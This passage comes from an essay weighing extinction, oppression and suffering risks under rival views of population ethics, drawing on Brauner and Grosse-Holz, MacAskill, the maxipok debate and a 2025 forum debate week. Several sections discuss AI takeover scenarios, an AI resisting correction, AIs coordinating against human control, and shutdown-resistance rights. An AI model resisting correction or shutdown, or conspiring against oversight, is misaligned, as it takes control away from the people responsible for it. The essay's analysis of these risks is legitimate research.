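The second row uses Greenblatt's estimate that half of people alive today would die. The other rows leave out deaths in the worlds where humanity survives, but counting those deaths would hardly change the figures. On the wide view, a takeover that usually leaves people alive is about a hundred times as bad as one that usually doesn't, because when people survive, later generations exist and live badly.

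That result depends on how many people the AI keeps. If it kept one in a hundred, and their descendants were also a hundredth as numerous, the loss would be about 0.8 trillion on the wide view. On the total view, the loss would be 50.27 trillion, almost the same as for extinction. Whether the AIs themselves had good lives would then matter far more on the total view, and those lives would count whether or not a few humans survived.

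Developers could learn something about the chance of human survival by testing whether AI systems protect people when doing so requires almost no sacrifice, and whether that concern lasts when the systems reason about their own goals. The chance also depends on how secure an AI would be when it took power. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people, because it would have more to fear from those it left alive.

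## Whether a surviving future would be good, and which outcomes can be changed

On the total view, most of the value of human survival comes from the lives that would follow, and those lives might be bad. In the illustration, preventing extinction becomes harmful once the chance of the suffering future passes about 50 per cent on the total view, or 0.64 per cent on the strict Asymmetry. Population ethics sets these thresholds, but we can't use it to work out whether the real chance is above or below them, or whether anyone can change that chance.

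### The case that survival is good on balance

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing extinction is good in expectation on most views where an outcome's value depends on the welfare of everyone in it. They expect nearly all future beings to live in scenarios where humanity's descendants settle space, so they focus on whether settling space would be good.

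Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine spreading today's world to other planets. For each person, there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders. They think the average human life is good, the average life on a factory farm is probably bad, and the lives of small wild animals may well be bad too. In their model, total welfare is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts a millionth as much as a person on the first method and a thousandth as much on the second. They put little weight on either result, because people in the past would probably have got such forecasts wrong.

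Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument concerns what future people will want. Powerful technology will let our descendants shape the world to suit their aims. Those aims could match what we would want after careful reflection, oppose it, or concern things we neither like nor dislike. They consider opposed aims unlikely, since far more people want others to be happy than want them to suffer.

Indifferent people could still mistreat digital workers. But a few altruists might outweigh the resulting misery by creating minds designed for happiness, since these would produce much more happiness per unit of resources than working minds would produce misery.

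### Where critics disagree

Critics who give suffering more weight dispute several of these assumptions. For example, they doubt that reflection would lead future people to avoid causing suffering. Species and cultures that favour their own growth are the ones that survive, so our descendants may want to spread life even when that spreads misery. Our descendants could make this mistake even if they shared most of our considered values.

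Good and bad outcomes may also differ in how easily they come about. Many people think a very good life needs several things together, such as freedom, friendship, knowledge and pleasure. Intense pain alone is enough to make a life terrible. If that is right, a future slightly short of the ideal could lose most of its value without containing any less suffering.

The remaining dispute is ethical. The total view implies that a paradise without suffering is worse than a world with any amount of torment, provided the second world also has enough lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. Someone who rejects it because they think no amount of mild happiness makes up for torment may think a mostly happy future is bad overall. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settling space would probably be bad on strongly suffering-focused views, at least if the universe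 is otherwise empty.

Few people probably want suffering for its own sake, so the case that a surviving future would be good depends mostly on how much our descendants would spend on creating happiness compared with the harm they would do through indifference. The evidence on this is very thin. In one estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future people will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones, and conclude that our descendants would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than they would create. Critics who keep the rest of the estimate but lower the ratio to ten to one reach the opposite conclusion.

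Survival would also let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that this option adds only 0.07 to the value of survival, on a scale where they let the value of the future range from −0.9 to 0.9. Wise descendants are unlikely to be in charge of the worst futures, as a later forum post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, points out.

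### If someone else would settle space instead

A pessimist about humanity might still want it to survive if its replacement would be worse. Let *p* be the chance that others would settle space after our extinction, and let *x* be how many times as bad their civilisation would be as ours. If ours would be bad, preventing extinction does good when *x* is greater than 1/*p*. If the chance of replacement is 50%, their civilisation would have to be more than twice as bad as ours.

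If AI causes the extinction, *p* may be close to 1, because the AI would already be here. The replacement would then only have to be slightly worse than us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that nearly all moral views would prefer settlement guided by human values to settlement by an AI with arbitrary goals, so even pessimists have a reason to support alignment research. Some critics suspect, very tentatively, that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans.

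Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that work to prevent extinction from causes other than AI, such as pandemics or nuclear war, also prevents smaller disasters that could leave survivors with worse values and less cooperation. They estimate that this added benefit is worth about half as much as preventing extinction itself. They don't extend this argument to AI, which they think is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a disaster from which humanity recovers. Their conclusion that preventing extinction is "robustly positive" applies to non-AI risks.

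### Survival or a better future

Someone can be confident that the future will be good and still doubt that securing survival is the best use of money. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which we survive deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring that we survive.

The argument divides the expected value of the future into two factors:

value of the future ≈ *S* × *F*.

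*S* is the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction or some equally complete failure. *F* is the value of the future if we avoid such a loss, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

MacAskill thinks that *S* is above 80 per cent and *F* is below 10 per cent. If they were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, guaranteeing survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 per cent of the best one, a gain of 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. The table shows the ratio for other estimates.

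| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

No project could make every future perfect, but small improvements follow a similar pattern. If *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is 10 per cent, raising *F* by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising *S* by one point.

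A free and prosperous civilisation could fall this far short, for example by mistreating digital minds or wasting most of the resources in space. Its citizens might not notice the loss, because life would be much better than it is today.

A second argument is that the worlds most likely to need saving may also have the least valuable futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of the best possible, while the badly run world has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. The two futures average 10 per cent. But if we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that we live in the badly run world, so the future we save is worth only 1.9 per cent on average, about a fifth as much.

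MacAskill guesses that the shortfall in surviving futures is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving. He also guesses that work on the shortfall is 10 to 100 times more neglected, but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. The last two roughly cancel, so taken literally, his guesses make work on the shortfall about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. The more modest conclusion, that the two are "in the same ballpark", reflects how little anyone knows about whether work on the shortfall would succeed. Much of it would need international rules rather than a technical fix, and new fields take years to produce results. But MacAskill was once very sceptical of AI safety for similar reasons, and dozens of organisations now work on it.

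### What the argument assumes about population ethics

If the good future in the illustration were only a tenth as good as the best feasible one, reaching the best would add about 453 trillion units on the total view, nine times what extinction would destroy. The wide view would count only the part of this gain that came from better lives, not the part that came from additional lives. A view that counts only people alive today would count almost none of it. The strict Asymmetry would also count almost none of it, because nobody would be miserable in either future.

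The two factors also don't match the distinction between extinction and oppression. The oppression future in the illustration is worth a tenth of the good one, so it counts as survival in this model. An AI takeover that left a nearly worthless future would count as a failure to survive, even if some people lived through it. Work against dictatorship can therefore fall under either factor.

Suffering risks lower *F* and can make it negative, but MacAskill mostly discusses making good futures better. In draft work that allows for moral uncertainty, he gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness. In the illustration, preventing extinction would be harmful if the chance of the suffering future exceeded about 20 per cent at the lower weight, or 9 per cent at the higher. MacAskill expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create great evils. He suspects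 that improving good futures is the higher priority, though he is "far from certain".

### Against simply minimising existential risk

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue against Bostrom's maxipok rule. In its main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable.

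Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with the government, and let *K*₀ and *K*₁ be the value of the future in each case if there is no catastrophe. The total effect is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

If the future is worth 100 without the government, the first part is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. The second is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. Under Maxipok, only the first part matters, so the government is the better choice, even though its overall effect is a loss of 4.

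The rule would still work if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. Bostrom has suggested that good enough civilisations may gradually approach the ideal. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator could learn what was right and not care, or avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide space between them, with some using their share well and others badly, which would leave the total value somewhere in the middle.

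Another defence of maxipok is that goodness has an upper limit, so many pleasant futures are about as good as possible. This defence is weak because it is much harder to believe that badness has a limit too. Suppose a happy civilisation around one star came close to the upper limit, while badness kept growing as suffering spread to the roughly 10²² star systems within reach. Then a chance of the worst future above about one in 10²² would make survival bad in expectation, which hardly anyone who defends maxipok would accept.

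A commenter under the forum post *Against Maxipok* points out that most permanent changes might leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. These changes would then count as existential catastrophes, so the rule would already require preventing them. This reply narrows the dispute but doesn't cover a permanent loss of 5 per cent, as in the world-government example.

### The 2025 debate week

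During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, users marked on a scale whether they thought additional effort would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. The organisers' wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image, with no written tally.

In the *Discussion Thread*, supporters of work to prevent extinction mostly doubted that anyone could predictably improve the distant future. Extinction is permanent, but new values and institutions may not last. One voter added that past visions of an ideal society often look bad today, while preventing extinction is worthwhile under most moral theories.

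Opponents answered that the future might not be good by default. If people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals, survival could bring enormous suffering. Another voter thought that AI would probably turn out easy to align but hard to govern, so dictatorship was the greater danger. Others thought preventing extinction already attracted more money and concern, because almost everyone has a selfish reason to want it.

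Some voters used person-affecting reasoning to rank extinction second. One argued that preventing extinction benefits only the billions who would otherwise die, while a surviving future could contain astronomical numbers of beings whose lives might go better or worse. Oppression ranks above extinction on the wide view for the same reason.

The organisers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. A takeover in which AIs killed everyone and built their own civilisation might therefore count as survival, and some voters counted most work against AI takeover as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. Others ignored the definition because it was so far from ordinary usage, so two people who wanted to fund the same AI safety project could have voted on opposite sides.

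The forum user jackva objected that few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would alienate potential allies. The first objection applies well to much AI safety work, but less well to underground refuges or welfare rules for digital minds.

### How likely are the three outcomes?

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

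The 27 per cent is a share of voters, not a probability estimate. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Researchers and voters also differ in what they know and why they chose to answer. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI as an important issue, which suggests that some were expressing unease rather than forecasting.

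Estimates can also refer to different events. One participant in the debate week, using its broad definition of extinction, put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent. That is compatible with Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for all existential catastrophes from AI if most of those catastrophes leave people or AIs in existence.

Combining two of the guesses shows how much the definition matters. Suppose Ord's 10 per cent consisted entirely of AI takeovers, and that a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, as Greenblatt guesses. The chance of extinction would then be 2.5 per cent, and the chance of survival without control of the future would be 7.5 per cent. With the illustration's figures, the expected loss on the total view would be 1.3 trillion units from extinction and 3.4 trillion from oppression. The expected loss from oppression would also be larger for someone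 who counted only people alive today.

There is no good estimate of the total chance of lasting oppression. Such an estimate would have to include both AI takeovers and dictatorships that people set up with the help of obedient AI. During the debate week, one participant thought some permanent settlement of values or power was considerably more likely this century than extinction, and another thought extinction was at least as likely. Neither guess is an estimate of oppression, because such a settlement could be good.

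There is no good estimate of the probability of vast suffering either. The experts that Caviola and Saad surveyed expected conscious machines by about 2050, but that is only one of the conditions for suffering on this scale. The uncertainty matters most for the strict Asymmetry, because guesses of 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent fall on opposite sides of its 0.64 per cent threshold, and we cannot tell from current evidence which is closer. On the total view, both guesses are so far below 50 per cent that the difference hardly affects whether survival is good.

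### What the main interventions would do

Most work on AI affects more than one of the three risks. The entries in this table are judgements about the likely direction of each effect, and nobody has measured how large the effects are.

| Effort | Extinction risk | Oppression risk | Suffering risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | lowers | lowers the risk from AI rule, might raise the risk from dictators | probably lowers, might raise through a near miss |
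| Slowing development | lowers if people use the time well | might lower or raise | might lower or raise |
| Safeguards against seizure of power | might raise if more groups control dangerous systems | lowers | lowers |
| Preventing conflict between AIs | lowers | might raise if AIs unite against people | lowers |
| Protecting digital minds | might lower or raise | might raise if AIs gain too much power | lowers |

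The effects of alignment research depend on what researchers try to build. MacAskill distinguishes value alignment, which gives an AI good aims, from corrigibility, which makes it accept correction from people. A third approach, control, prevents an AI from doing harm even if it tries.

Corrigibility and control lower the risk that AI will kill everyone, but they leave power with whoever gives the orders. A perfectly obedient system could be what a dictator needs. A value-aligned system might refuse to help with a coup, and if it took power itself, it might let people run a flourishing society on Earth. But it might also resist correction if its designers had made a mistake. MacAskill accepts that there may be a trade-off.

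Such a mistake could produce the near miss that worries people with suffering-focused views. Suppose alignment work lowers the chance of extinction by five percentage points, with nine-tenths of that probability moving to the good future and one-tenth to the suffering future. The work is then worth about 2 trillion units on the total view, but −0.23 trillion on the strict Asymmetry.

The second figure assumes an AI that killed everyone would create no suffering afterwards. If it would have created the suffering future in a tenth of those cases anyway, the alignment work would not change the risk of suffering and would be good on both views. How much to worry about near misses therefore depends on what a completely misaligned AI would do.

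Slowing AI development could give researchers time to make systems safer and governments time to decide how to treat digital minds. But a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. MacAskill thinks leaders might still agree to slow down, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten their power. Each side could also gain more from a guaranteed share of the benefits than from gambling on winning everything.

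Giving a single country or project a secure lead is one way to slow down safely, but it increases the danger of dictatorship. MacAskill therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, a worldwide project, or a lead shared by several companies in one country. The enforcement powers that worried Bostrom present a similar danger.

**Safeguards against seizure of power.** Many people worry about dictatorship, but MacAskill notes that very few work on preventing military coups that rely on AI. Countries outside the United States could keep some influence by building data centres and chip factories. Governments could also put expiry dates on major agreements about AI and space. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Expiry dates would make a bad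 agreement easier to correct, though each renewal would give powerful groups another chance to seek control.

Spreading power increases the risk of extinction if any of the groups that hold it could build a system capable of killing everyone. The world-government example involves the same trade-off, since concentrated power there prevented extinction but made the future worse.

**Preventing conflict between AIs.** Research on bargaining could help AI systems reach agreements without threats or war. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect advanced civilisations to find ways to cooperate well, because doing so usually benefits everyone. Their critics point out that rational opponents can still fail to make a deal, for example when neither can trust the other to keep it. Better bargaining between AIs would prevent some of the worst suffering and protect people who might die in an AI war. The same skills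 could help AIs conspire against human control, so this research needs to aim for agreements that include people's interests.

**Protecting digital minds.** If AIs can feel, rules against cruelty to them would directly reduce suffering. MacAskill also suggests that paying AIs and treating them well would give them less reason to seize power. But a right not to be altered or shut down could make a dangerous system harder to stop, and AIs with full economic rights could eventually own most of the economy. Basic welfare rules avoid most of these dangers. Temporary rules on the broader rights seem wise, since nobody yet knows which AIs, if any, have interests to protect.

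### Which efforts the views share

Preventing a cruel and permanent dictatorship has some value on every view in the illustration, because both people alive today and later generations would suffer under it. The wide view gives this work the greatest relative weight, and the strict Asymmetry gives it much more weight if life under the regime would be worse than no life at all. Preventing wars between powerful AIs also has broad support across these views, because such wars could kill people alive today and lead to threats of mass suffering later.

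People who hold the total view and people who count only the living both have reason to support alignment research. Those who hold the strict Asymmetry can also support it if it makes misery less likely overall, but they have reason to oppose research that saves humanity while adding even a small chance of vast suffering.

People who care mainly about the living and people who care mainly about civilisation's survival disagree about how long a delay should be. Protecting digital minds is urgent on suffering-focused views but matters little to someone who counts only people alive today, unless it also makes a takeover less likely. The views differ most on underground refuges that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. These could be worth a great deal on the total view, but on the strict Asymmetry they would do harm if the survivors' descendants faced a substantial risk of misery.
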